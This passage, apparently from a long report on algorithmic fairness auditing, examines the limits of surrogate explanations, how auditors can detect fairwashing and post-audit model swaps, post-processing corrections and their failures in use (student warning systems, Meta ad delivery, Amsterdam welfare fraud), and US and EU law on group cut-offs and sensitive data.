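| LIME: worst group's fidelity below average | 21.4 | 6.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Global surrogates: worst group's fidelity below average | 13.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Difference between groups in average error | 4.9 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 1.4 |

The first two rows count mistakes in either direction, whereas in the last row opposite mistakes cancel out. When LIME explained the neural network for income, its fidelity differed by 20.6 points between men and women, but its average error differed by only 0.8 points. Many people got a wrong explanation, yet the gap between the sexes would have looked about right.

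These honest copies would have misstated the gaps between groups by five points or less (the bar exam figure is an average across pairs of racial groups). The copy in the hiring example understates the gap by 18 points, so an auditor who found such a copy should ask how the company made it. But four datasets are too few to set a firm limit on the error to expect from an honest copy.

Balagopalan and colleagues reduced LIME's fidelity gaps on three of the four datasets by giving more weight to the cases it got wrong. For decision trees, they tried balancing the number of examples from each group, but this mostly did not help and in one case made the gap much wider.

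SHAP had no fidelity gaps when it used all the inputs, because its attributions add up to the model's output by construction. High fidelity is therefore not evidence that a SHAP explanation is informative.

### Different methods, different reasons

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly explain models' predictions. Of these, 22 almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. An interviewee described a loan refusal where one method showed a bankruptcy as a reason to refuse and another showed it as a reason not to.

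Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods, including LIME and SHAP. For a neural network trained on COMPAS data, which had only seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders for some defendants. For a model that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs put fewer than one in ten of the most important words in the same position. However, LIME and SHAP gave very similar rankings for regions of photographs.

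In a separate survey, 25 researchers and practitioners looked at pairs of conflicting explanations. In 86% of the responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

Some disagreements arise because the methods measure different things. In the earlier loan example, SHAP gave income an attribution of zero because it averaged income's effect over both orders of revealing the inputs. A method that removed income from the complete application would give −0.15. Both figures are correct, so an audit report needs to state what its method measures.

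*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them more often. This could make a developer's work easier, but two methods can agree and both give misleading explanations. It also doesn't help an auditor examining a model already in use.

### What the impossibility theorems prove

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for some questions, SHAP and every other attribution method that is both complete and linear can be no better than tossing a coin. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the case being explained and its average output over a set of comparison cases. A method is linear if, when a model's output is the sum of a separate curve for each input, each input's attribution depends only on that input's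 curve. Integrated Gradients, a method often used on neural networks, also has both properties.

Suppose a hiring model's score depends only on years of experience, an applicant with four years scores 60, and the average score is 50. Completeness then fixes the attribution for experience at +10. As long as those two scores stay the same, the attribution is +10 whether a fifth year would raise the applicant's score, lower it or leave it unchanged. The applicant therefore can't use it to work out whether another year would help.

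The main theorem covers any test that uses an attribution to choose between two descriptions of how a model responds to small changes in an input, such as "no response" and "a noticeable response". Let specificity be the chance that the test correctly reports no response, and sensitivity the chance that it correctly reports a response. Both are worst cases over all the models that fit the description. Then

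specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A coin toss also scores 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.

The proof assumes that the input can vary continuously around the case in question, and that some of the comparison cases lie outside the range of changes the auditor is asking about. The model must also be flexible enough to behave in any way near the case and still produce whatever outputs the proof requires elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size are flexible enough, but linear models are not, and SHAP describes linear models correctly. The proof also assumes that the auditor knows nothing about the model beyond the attribution. Bilodeau and colleagues say that the proof extends to inputs with more than a few distinct values, so it does not cover yes-or-no inputs.

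A worst case might be rare in practice, so the researchers also trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image collections. They tested whether explanation methods could show if raising or lowering an input would increase the model's output, and if the output was unusually sensitive to that input. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to chance in almost every test. LIME and other methods that look only at the model's behaviour near the case did much better on some of the tabular data, but no method did well on images. The networks were small, and the results shown cover changes of up to a tenth of an input's range, so the results are weaker evidence about large changes.

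Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the model directly by changing the input many times and recording the outputs. In one of their examples, an auditor wants to know whether small changes to any of ten inputs, alone or together, can move the output by more than 1%. If the output can't change faster than the inputs do, about 20,000 queries give a more than 90% chance of finding such an effect, with no false alarms. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs varied together, so testing a single suspected input, such as a gap in employment, takes far fewer.

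*Explainable AI needs formalization* also warns against assuming that an input important to the model must be related to the outcome. Suppose applicants' test scores reflect both their skill and how lenient their examiner was. Leniency is unrelated to who is qualified, but an accurate model would subtract it from the test score to get a better estimate of skill. LIME and SHAP would both give leniency some importance. That would be correct, since the model uses it, but an auditor would be wrong to conclude that lenient examiners had weaker candidates.

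### Detecting explanations that flatter the system

Explanations can also make a model look fairer than it is, which researchers call fairwashing. One way to detect it is to compare a surrogate's fidelity, or how closely it matches the original model's predictions, across subgroups. Shamsabadi et al. (2022), in *Washing the Unwashable*, found that fidelity varied significantly more between subgroups in deliberately misleading surrogates than in honest ones. The test also worked against an adversary who knew about it and tried to evade it.

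But surrogates built in good faith have fidelity gaps too, as Balagopalan and colleagues' results for income and the bar exam show. A large gap is therefore a reason to investigate but doesn't prove deception. The test also requires the system's real decisions, and a company that wants to mislead an auditor may not supply them.

#### Comparing two sources

In *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023) study audits in which the auditor can query a system only through an interface that the company runs. They prove that the auditor can't detect altered answers from that source alone if the answers meet the fairness threshold, however many queries the auditor makes. A surrogate trained on the altered answers could match them perfectly and still misdescribe the system that makes the real decisions.

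The auditor therefore needs a second source that the company doesn't control, such as what ordinary users see. During the 2024 European Parliament elections, researchers found significant discrepancies between TikTok's official data interface and its public one. Such discrepancies can have innocent causes, but an auditor needs both sources to notice them.

The two sources needn't match perfectly for an auditor to detect manipulation. Suppose the auditor guesses users' sex from their names and is right 94.2% of the time, the figure in Garcia Bourrée and colleagues' experiment. In 127 comparisons, an honest company would produce about seven mismatches on average, and 13 or more would occur only about 3% of the time. If the company had altered a tenth of its answers, there would be about 19 mismatches on average, and a threshold of 13 mismatches would catch the manipulation about 94% of the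 time. If it had altered a twentieth, the auditor would catch it only slightly more than half the time. In the experiment, which used income data, an audit with 127 comparisons out of 750 queries detected manipulation 70% of the time.

The auditor must get the 94.2% figure from a source other than the company. If the company persuaded the auditor that names indicate the wrong sex 15% of the time, 19 mismatches would look normal.

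#### Checking for selective explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have reversed a decision, such as "with €10,000 more income, you would have got the loan". A decision usually has many such explanations. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) imagine a lender that tells a rejected woman she needed a higher income and two more years of work, but not that she would also have got the loan if she had been a man (*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*). The lender says it prefers explanations with the fewest changes, so it should have given her the one about gender.

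Hinns and colleagues tested whether an auditor could detect such choices at three levels of access to the company's procedure. Even full access was often not enough, because ordinary variation between explanations was frequently larger than the effect of selecting them. They recommend preventing such choices instead, through standard procedures that others can reproduce. For example, a company could be required to register its method and its rule for ranking explanations before anyone asks for one.

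It is hard to recognise that the explanation is selective, but an auditor who can query the model can easily find the discrimination it hides, by resubmitting the woman's application with her sex changed.

#### When the model changes after the audit

A good explanation of the audited model is of little use if the company then switches to another one. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculated how much room this leaves. In their analysis, the auditor checks the model's decisions on B people from a dataset, and the company may later use any model that gives those B people the same decisions. However well the auditor chooses whom to check, the company can widen the gap in selection rates by at least

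(N − B)/s

where s is the size of the larger group and N is the number of decisions that would widen the gap if reversed. In the hiring example, N is 420, made up of the 300 people rejected from group A and the 120 selected from group B, and s is 600. If the auditor checks 100 people, the company can add at least 320/600 = 0.53 to the existing gap of 0.20. The bound reaches zero only when the auditor checks all 420.

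This is a worst case, because few companies could or would use a model that makes arbitrary decisions about everyone the auditor didn't check. In experiments with ordinary models, Verma and colleagues found much smaller changes. With logistic regression on the COMPAS data, very little manipulation was possible once the auditor had checked more than about 50 people. The analysis also assumes a single audit, and repeated audits and monitoring of real decisions would make a switch harder to hide.

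### The case for readable models

Some researchers think auditors should not have to rely on surrogate models. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that decisions with serious consequences should come from models that people can read. A surrogate must be wrong somewhere, since a perfect one would make the original unnecessary. If it is right about 90% of decisions, a person who receives an explanation can't know whether the decision about them is in the other 10%.

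A surrogate can also match the original model's decisions while computing them differently. ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, with race as one of the inputs, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS appears to use age in a more complicated way than the simple model allowed. Race might therefore have stood in for something the simple model left out. Her criticism does not affect ProPublica's separate comparison of error rates, which used the COMPAS scores directly.

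Rudin also disputes the common belief that readable models are less accurate. A model with three rules about age and past crimes predicted reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 pieces of information. Using less information also reduces data-entry mistakes. If staff enter each item wrongly 1% of the time, 73% of forms with 130 items will contain at least one mistake.

This argument is strongest for tabular data with meaningful inputs, which many hiring and credit systems use. It is less certain for other data, and even on tables the result can depend on the task. In Craven and Shavlik's tests, neural networks beat decision trees trained on the same data every time, though better methods for building readable models have appeared since. An employer can train both kinds of model and compare them before choosing. If the readable one is about as accurate, it is hard to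 justify using the other for decisions about people's jobs.

A readable model can still be unfair. A rule that rejects everyone with less than three years of unbroken employment would harm group B even if everyone could read it. But if the rule were readable, a rejected applicant could point to it and challenge it, and no expert could offer a rival explanation that left it out. Rudin's advice is mainly for those who build, buy or regulate systems, since an auditor usually has to examine whatever system the company already uses.

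### When the explainer has something to hide

In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) object more to the conflict of interest in explaining opaque models than to the models themselves. A developer looking for faults in its own model wants the most informative explanation, whereas a bank explaining a refusal to a customer who might sue wants one that is hard to challenge.

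A bank can choose among many explanations for a decision, because a complicated model has no single true reason for it. In one credit dataset, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 counterfactual explanations for each person. The bank can also choose the explanation method, its settings, the comparison cases and the model itself. On a diabetes dataset, two types of model made the same prediction for 94% of cases, but SHAP could explain the same prediction differently depending on the model. The bank could make all these choices in its own favour without stating anything false.

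Bordt and colleagues argue that an examiner who can query the model to check the bank's explanations should instead ignore them and test the model directly for discrimination. Seeing the source code would not make the explanations reliable, because the examiner could confirm that the bank had used a method properly but not that it was the right method.

Popoola and Sheppard add that no amount of data on past decisions can establish whether a model's reasoning is fair without assumptions about what causes what. Direct tests partly solve this problem by isolating the effect of one input, but they can't show whether, for example, membership of group B led to the career breaks.

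Bordt and colleagues overstate their case when they call explanations useless once an examiner can query the model. Their argument applies to explanations that the company supplies. But an auditor who builds a surrogate model chooses the method and, like a developer looking for faults, has no reason to hide the findings.

### Using a copy to decide what to test

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* treats explanations as signals to use alongside other ways of checking a model. This is the most convincing defence of surrogates, because direct tests need a starting point and a surrogate can suggest one. Suppose the hiring system has 20 inputs. Two or three of them can be combined in 1,330 ways, so testing one change to each combination on 48 rejected applications would take 63,840 queries. The earlier decision tree pointed to unbroken employment, and testing one change to that input on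 the same applications would take 48 queries.

Liu and Yang's audits of medical models show why the second step is essential. The language model's reports included nearly all the planted flaws, so they were useful as leads, but most of the reports that could be checked failed a test on the medical model itself.

An auditor has reason to keep looking even when a copy shows no problem. An auditor who relied on the copy with an impact ratio of 0.96 would have had no hint that career breaks mattered. It is therefore safer to measure gaps from the system's own decisions first, and then use a copy to look for their causes.

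| Audit question | What a surrogate contributes | What answers the question |
|---|---|---|
| What broad pattern do the decisions follow? | A readable summary | The surrogate, if its fidelity is high for each group and each decision |
| Which inputs should the auditor test? | A shortlist | The surrogate, since a wrong lead costs only a few queries |
| Do selection rates or error rates differ between groups? | Nothing reliable | The system's decisions, plus true outcomes for error rates |
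| Does an input affect decisions? | A suspicion | Resubmitting applications with only that input changed |
| What could a rejected applicant change to succeed? | Suggestions | Running the system on the changed application |
| Is the system free of a particular bias? | Nothing, even if the copy shows no bias | Direct tests on a large sample, which can only limit how big the bias could be |
| Is the audited model the one in use? | Nothing | Real decisions from a source the company doesn't control |

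An auditor who receives only a surrogate made by the company can't answer even the first of these questions, because checking the surrogate's fidelity requires comparing it with the system's real decisions.

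## Whether corrected outputs stay fair in use and whether the law allows them

An auditor who has found a gap between groups in a system's real decisions can recommend a correction, such as a separate cut-off for each group. In the hiring example, cut-offs of 70 for group A and 60 for group B gave both groups a true positive rate of 0.70 and a false positive rate of 0.15. Those rates were measured on past applicants and may not hold if future applicants differ or recruiters overrule the system. If the two groups are men and women, American employment law probably forbids the separate cut-offs.

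### When the share of qualified people changes

Suppose the employer advertises more widely next year, and the share of group B applicants who are qualified falls from 40% to 25%. Qualified and unqualified applicants each look the same as before. Group A doesn't change, and its selection rate stays at 0.425.

| Group B | When the employer set the cut-offs | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Share qualified | 0.40 | 0.25 |
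| True positive rate | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| False positive rate | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Selection rate | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Impact ratio | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| Precision | 0.76 | 0.61 |

The system still satisfies equalized odds exactly, but it now fails the four-fifths rule.

Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, proved that this happens in general. If only the share of qualified people changes, a group's error rates stay the same, because each is calculated among the qualified alone or the unqualified alone. The selection rate mixes the two:

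selection rate = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR

When p changes, the selection rate changes by that amount times (TPR − FPR). Here that is −0.15 × 0.55, or about −0.08. An employer who has equalized selection rates will therefore keep them equal only if this product is the same in both groups, or if the system is no better than chance at recognising qualified people.

Asiaee and Aryan's remedy has three steps, none of which requires waiting to see how the new applicants turn out:

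1. Estimate the new share of qualified people in each group.
2. Adjust the scores to match.
3. Choose new cut-offs that equalize the selection rates.

For yes-or-no decisions, the employer can do the first step by solving the formula for p. Group B's new selection rate is 0.2875 before rounding, so p = (0.2875 − 0.15)/(0.70 − 0.15) = 0.25. The second step lowers the estimated odds that each applicant is qualified. If the system outputs probabilities, someone from group B who would have scored 0.60 now scores 0.43.

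In a test on invented data, the remedy reduced the gap in selection rates from 0.106 to 0.020 and lowered accuracy by about two percentage points. Most of that reduction came from the new cut-offs, since resetting them without adjusting the scores reduced the gap to 0.023. The adjusted scores are more useful for estimating how many mistakes the system will make before anyone knows the outcomes. The remedy also widened the gap in error rates from 0.029 to about 0.15, so an employer still has to choose which measure to prioritize.

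All of this depends on qualified and unqualified people looking the same to the system as before. Asiaee and Aryan created the shifts in their tests, so the assumption held, but it might not hold in hiring. If unqualified applicants from group B started using a language model to write their applications, their false positive rate might rise from 0.15 to 0.25 while p stayed at 0.40. The selection rate would then be 0.43, and the formula would give a p of 0.51. The employer would conclude that group B had become better qualified, when in fact the system was selecting more of the group's unqualified applicants.

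### When people overrule the system

Correcting a system's outputs also does not control how people use them. The new cut-offs removed 45 people from group A's shortlist and added 28 to group B's, all with scores near the cut-off. If recruiters can see the scores and they reinstate 20 of the 45 and drop 14 of the 28, the selection rates become 275/600 = 0.46 and 134/400 = 0.34, and the impact ratio falls from 0.87 to 0.73.

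An auditor who examined only the system would find that the correction worked. The auditor should also compare the final decisions with the system's and ask about any pattern in the differences, since the recruiters may have good reasons for each change.

### Six corrections on a student warning system

Many colleges buy systems that predict which students will drop out, so that advisers can offer them help. The college usually can't change the model, so post-processing is an obvious option. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested what such a college could achieve.

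They obtained 168,550 records of first-semester students from a public college in Ontario. They couldn't experiment on the vendor's live system, so they trained a replica of the same general type, a combination of many decision trees, on half the records. They used a quarter of the records to calibrate the replica and set up the corrections, and the last quarter, 42,138 students, to test them. None of the six corrections involved inspecting or retraining the replica.

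- GetFair looks for a single cut-off that balances fairness and accuracy.
- Decoupled classifiers recalibrate the scores separately for each group.
- Reject-option classification changes decisions near the cut-off.
- Modification with bias scores (MBS) reverses the predictions it rates as most biased.
- Bias mitigation uses a surrogate model to estimate how each prediction would change if the student belonged to another group.
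- Group-balanced conformal prediction (GBCP), in the researchers' version, sets group cut-offs so that about half of each group is predicted to succeed.

The table shows the results for domestic and international students. A "missed" student is one who the system predicted would complete the programme but who did not, so no adviser would have contacted them.

| Correction | Gap in predicted success | Domestic students missed | International students missed | Predictions changed |
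|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 points | 44% | 56% | |
| GetFair | 12 | 50% | 56% | 942 |
| Decoupled classifiers | 16 | 44% | 56% | 0 |
| Reject-option | 21 | 38% | 58% | 1,141 |
| MBS | 16 | 44% | 55% | 76 |
| Bias mitigation | 20 | 44% | 77% | 706 |
| GBCP | 3 (reversed) | 16% | 9% | 15,485 |

GetFair narrowed the gap in predicted success by missing more struggling domestic students. GBCP nearly closed the gap and missed far fewer struggling students, but only by flagging about half of all students. With 3,000 new students and 15 advisers, each adviser would have about 100 flagged students in the first weeks of term. Flagging that many might be reasonable if the help were a text message, but not if it were a series of meetings.

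Reject-option classification and bias mitigation widened the gap because McConvey and colleagues had programmed both to treat the smallest group as the disadvantaged one. International students were the smaller group, but the system already predicted success for 92% of them and only 76% of domestic students. When the researchers instead favoured the group with the lower rate, reject-option classification reduced the gap to 8.6 points, while bias mitigation changed nothing. The two failures are therefore mostly evidence against carelessly assuming that the smallest group is disadvantaged, and a college could avoid the failure in reject-option classification by specifying which group to favour.

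It is also debatable which group was disadvantaged. McConvey and colleagues call international students the advantaged group because the system predicted success for more of them. But students predicted to succeed get no help, and even before bias mitigation, the system missed a larger share of struggling students among international students than among other students. Mitigation raised the share of struggling international students it missed from 56% to 77%.

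MBS cut the gender gap in true positive rates from 3.5 points to 0.3 by predicting success for nearly everyone. As a result, the system missed 84% of struggling women, up from 56%, and 73% of struggling men, up from 41%. McConvey and colleagues use the term "fairness theatre" for results like this, where the figures on a college's dashboard converge but students are no better served.

Small groups fared badly under every method. The test data included only 42 students whose gender was either unrecorded or recorded as something other than male or female, and the published rates imply that 18 of them succeeded. Three of the corrections raised this group's true positive rate from 0.667 to 0.722, a difference of one student. No method can reliably set a cut-off for a group of that size.

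The replica may not make the same errors as the vendor's system, and McConvey and colleagues had no data to check this. The records also came from a single college. But the researchers split the records at random, so the test students were much like those used to set the corrections. The failures therefore happened without any shift in the population, and a shift would probably have made them worse.

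### When the system predicts the wrong thing

The college counted students who transferred to another institution as failures, and no correction addressed this problem. A system could therefore be equally accurate for every group and still flag students who didn't need help.

The best-known case of an algorithm predicting the wrong target comes from American health care. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied a commercial system that chose patients for a programme of extra care by ranking them on how much their care was likely to cost. At the score that automatically qualified a patient, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to get in. The system predicted costs about equally well for both groups. But American health care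 spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so costs understated how much care Black patients needed.

An auditor who compared the system's predictions with recorded costs would have found little to correct. Lowering the cut-off for Black patients would have admitted more of them, but the system would still have ranked them by cost and left out people who were very ill but had received little care. Obermeyer and colleagues worked with the manufacturer to make the system predict a combination of health and cost instead. This reduced the measured bias, which was how many more chronic conditions Black patients had than other patients with the same score, by 84%.

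This result shows how much the choice of target can matter, but a better target isn't always available. Hospitals record diagnoses as well as bills, while an employer may have only past managers' ratings.

### Meta's correction for advertisements

Meta, which owns Facebook, has used a correction on a much larger scale. In June 2022, the U.S. Department of Justice accused the company of discriminating when it chose which users saw housing advertisements, according to the department's summary of *United States v. Meta Platforms*. In the settlement, Meta agreed to build what it calls the Variance Reduction System.

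Meta holds an automatic auction for each advertising space on a user's screen. Each advertisement's value is the advertiser's bid times the estimated chance that the user will respond, plus a quality score. The new system raises or lowers the bid without changing those estimates. If an advertisement has reached too few women, the system can bid more for users who are likely to reduce the imbalance. It measures the audience repeatedly while the advertisement runs, so it can respond to changes that would make a fixed cut-off fail.

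The target is a small "variance", which is half the sum of the differences between each group's share of the views and its share of the eligible audience. If the eligible audience is half men and half women but men receive 40% of the views, the variance is ½ × (0.10 + 0.10) = 0.10, or 10%. Meta has to keep the variance to 10% or less by gender for 91.7% of housing advertisements with at least 1,000 views, and by race for 81% of them. It estimates users' race from their surnames and postcodes.

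Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, tested the system from outside. They bought pairs of identical advertisements at $20 each, for products such as golf equipment and university courses, and labelled one advertisement in each pair as a housing advertisement to switch the system on. They ran 36 pairs, half to study race and half to study gender.

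Without the system, the variance by race was above 10% in all 18 tests. With it, the variance was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. Variance by gender needed less correction because it was already below 5% in 15 of 18 tests. Imana and colleagues couldn't see the eligible audience's real composition, so they estimated it from the average result of the corrected advertisements. As a result, the corrected results may look somewhat closer to the target than they are. A simpler comparison, using an advertisement for a hair product, doesn't have this weakness. About 60% to 65% of the advertisement's views went to Black users without the system, and 43% to 44% with it.

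On average, the corrected advertisements reached 9.8% fewer people and cost advertisers 12% more per thousand people reached. In four of the six tests with the hair product, fewer people in both groups saw the advertisement. Meta had voluntarily extended the system to job and credit advertisements, but it was much weaker there. When Imana and colleagues labelled the hair product as a job or credit advertisement, 55% to 60% of views still went to Black users.

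Imana and colleagues also found gaps in the settlement. It counts views instead of people, so showing an advertisement once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly equal. It also counts every advertisement equally, however many people see it. In a sample of political advertisements, the largest 19% received 79% of views. If housing advertisements follow the same pattern, Meta could leave most views uncorrected and still meet the target for race. There is no evidence that Meta did this, but the official reviewer, whom Meta pays, would have trouble detecting it because the reviewer mainly recalculates the variance from figures that Meta supplies and receives no information about costs.

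The loss of reach was avoidable. When Imana and colleagues divided the same budget equally between Black men, Black women, white men and white women and ran a separate campaign for each, they usually reached more people in every group than Meta's system did. But this method openly targets people by race and sex, which Meta designed its system to avoid.

Court oversight was due to last until 27 June 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*.

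### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

Amsterdam tried to remove bias from its Smart Check model before putting it into use. The model assessed welfare applications and flagged some for investigation. The city adjusted the training data rather than the outputs, so the project did not test post-processing, but it is still useful evidence about whether a correction that works in testing will last.

Amsterdam took more care than many other cities. It tested its welfare fraud model, found bias and revised it. According to *Amsterdam’s AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare*, a blog post by a technology speaker, Mark, the first version unfairly targeted migrants and men, and the city responded by reweighting the data. Rotterdam, by contrast, told the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether its own fraud model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately (*Amsterdam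 spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*).

Reweighting makes some past cases count for more in training than others. Suppose staff had flagged 40% of migrants and 20% of an equally large group of other applicants, or 30% overall. Each flagged migrant would get a weight of 0.30/0.40 = 0.75, and each flagged person in the other group a weight of 0.30/0.20 = 1.5. With matching changes for the people not flagged, the weighted rate in both groups would be 30%, and a model trained on these cases would be less likely to associate migrants with fraud.

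Amsterdam's pilot ran from April to July 2023, according to the city's entry in the Dutch register of algorithms. The model used 15 pieces of information about each applicant, and an employee checked its results. Some bias remained in the pilot, including bias against women, and the city abandoned the model. The Rainforest Journalism Fund records this in its summary of a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the newspaper *Trouw*. Guo and Geiger (2025) reported the story for *MIT Technology Review* in *Inside Amsterdam’s high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI*.

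Bias against women appeared after a correction for bias against other groups, possibly because the new applicants differed from those in the training data or because balancing one characteristic unbalanced another. The pilot's failure doesn't show which explanation is right, but it does support running a pilot, since the city found the problem before adopting the model permanently.

Discussing fraud detection in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, Hilde Weerts argues that governments should deal with the deeper causes of discrimination instead of applying "some optimization on top". She adds that it might be better to focus on preventing fraud in the first place.

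### The conflict in American employment law

A correction that stays fair in use may still be illegal. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 bars employers from adjusting the scores of employment-related tests, using different cut-offs or otherwise altering the results on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Congress was responding to "race norming", in which government job agencies reported each applicant's test result as a percentile within that applicant's racial group.

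If groups A and B are racial groups, cut-offs of 70 and 60 are very close to what Congress meant to prohibit. Rejecting some of group A's selected applicants at random would also alter results by race. It would be risky for an employer to base a hiring process on the argument that an AI system's assessment of a CV isn't a "test". The averaging method in *CAFP* has a better chance of being lawful, because an applicant's corrected score is the same whichever group they belong to.

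The same Act also wrote disparate-impact liability into Title VII. An employer can therefore be sued both for leaving a gap alone and for closing it in the most direct way. The Supreme Court addressed this conflict in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven had thrown out the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates had done much better than Black candidates and the city feared a disparate-impact claim. The Court ruled against the city, holding that an employer may take such a race-based step only if it has strong evidence that it would otherwise be liable.

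But the Court also accepted that employers designing a test can consider how to make it fair to people of every race. The two rules are therefore often compatible. An employer may change what a test measures for everyone before using it, but may not change the results by race afterwards.

### Looking for a less discriminatory model

The safest option for most American employers is therefore to look for a less discriminatory alternative, an equally effective model with less disparate impact. Such alternatives often exist because many models can be about equally accurate overall while making different mistakes.

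Suppose the vendor of the hiring system trains 200 versions, leaving out different inputs, changing the definition of a good employee or varying the training settings. It discards every version that is more than one percentage point less accurate than the best. Forty remain, with impact ratios from 0.58 to 0.76. The vendor picks the version with 0.76, which ignores breaks in employment. It must then test that version on new applicants, because the highest of 40 ratios is probably high partly by luck. On the new applicants, the ratio might be 0.72.

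The vendor needs to know people's groups to compare the versions, but the chosen model doesn't use them. It applies the same rule and cut-off to everyone.

In the example, the ratio of 0.72 still fails the four-fifths rule, and there may be no equally accurate model that passes. Someone also has to decide what counts as equally effective. One percentage point less accuracy means ten more mistakes per thousand applicants, which some employers would consider trivial and others would not. An employer who rents a system can't run the search, and can only compare rival products or ask the vendor to run it.

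Some critics would object that choosing a model for its effect on racial groups is still a decision based on race. The Office of Legal Counsel makes a similar objection to the pressure that the 1978 guidelines put on employers. The best reply is that nobody has earned a place under a model that isn't yet in use, whereas the candidates in New Haven had already studied for and taken the exam when the city discarded it.

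### Using sensitive data in the European Union

In the EU, an organisation may have trouble finding out whether its system is biased, because data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, health, religion and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not among them, so ordinary data protection rules apply to them. The original AI Act let providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems, use special category data to detect and correct bias.

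The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced that provision with a broader one, Article 4a. It extends the permission to deployers of high-risk systems, such as employers who use them, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, as Fazlioglu, in *Rewriting the rules of AI*, notes. The use must be strictly necessary and meet six conditions:

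- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
- Technical limits restrict re-use, with up-to-date security and privacy measures.
- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents that access.
- No other party receives or can access the data.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or when the retention period ends if that comes first.
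- Its records explain why it needed the data.

The National Law Review reported that the EU's data protection authorities had asked in January 2026 for the permission to stay narrow. The conditions mostly reflect that request, and some fit badly with what auditors need. An employer can probably satisfy the condition about synthetic data, since Zaccour and colleagues found that such data often hides the gaps an auditor is looking for. The bar on access by other parties is harder to satisfy because, read strictly, it would stop an employer from giving an outside auditor the records, though the employer could still supply counts for each group.

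The duty to delete the data conflicts with checking whether a correction lasts. If the share of qualified people in an ethnic group changes a year later, the employer will have to collect the data again to notice. Group cut-offs are more difficult, because the employer must know every new applicant's group for as long as it uses the cut-offs. It isn't clear that this continuing use of the data would count as strictly necessary to correct a bias.

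Article 4a also covers only the use of data, so it does not permit treating people differently. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), the EU's Court of Justice rejected a Swedish rule that let universities appoint a candidate of the under-represented sex over a better qualified one. An employer with a lower cut-off for women would face a similar challenge unless it could show that the women it selected were equally qualified.

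### Whether group cut-offs are themselves discrimination

The objection to group cut-offs is that they make a person's result depend on group membership. Of the two near-identical applicants who each scored 62, only the one from group B gets the job. Benítez-Peña and colleagues show that if a model's original outputs differ between groups, any post-processing that makes them independent of group has to take group into account. The people who lose out from the correction also did nothing to cause the gap.

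Defenders of separate cut-offs reply that the same score can mean different things in different groups. A test in English may underestimate how well a recent immigrant can do a job that needs little English. If immigrants who score 62 do the job as well as others who score 68, a single cut-off treats equally able people differently, which separate cut-offs would correct.

An auditor can check whether this defence applies by comparing the people near the cut-offs. In the hiring example, 57% of the people newly selected from group B were qualified, compared with 67% of those newly rejected from group A. The score did not underrate group B's marginal applicants relative to group A's, so the defence fails. If 80% of those newly selected from group B had been qualified, the defence would have succeeded, and the original cut-offs would have rejected stronger candidates in favour of weaker ones.

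The employer in the example would have to argue instead that qualified people should have the same chance of selection whatever their group. The corrected system achieves this, since it selects 70% of the qualified applicants in each group. But supporters of this argument should acknowledge that some people will lose a job to someone who was less likely to be qualified.

Defenders also question whether avoiding group labels makes a moral difference. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) points out that Meta's system doesn't explicitly use demographic attributes when it bids, but that if it achieves its goal, the effect is the same as if it did. This gives people who approve of Meta's correction less reason to object to one that uses group labels openly, which is easier to audit, but it also gives people who think group cut-offs are discrimination a reason to object to Meta's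 system.

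## Whether legal duties to audit produce informative audits

An employer can't correct a gap between groups, or defend it in court, until somebody has measured it. Employers who expect a bad result have little reason to measure the gap, and outsiders often can't get the records. Some governments have therefore made audits compulsory.

### Arguments about compulsory audits

Supporters argue that a legal duty creates steady demand for auditors and gives them access to records that a company would rather keep private, both of which voluntary audits lack. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* compares AI auditors with the accounting firms that check large companies' books and stake their reputations on the result. It cites Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving Enron's books. The example is also evidence against relying on reputation,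 because the risk of ruin didn't stop Andersen from approving the books. The coalition, an American advocacy group, advised on several of the audit bills it praises.

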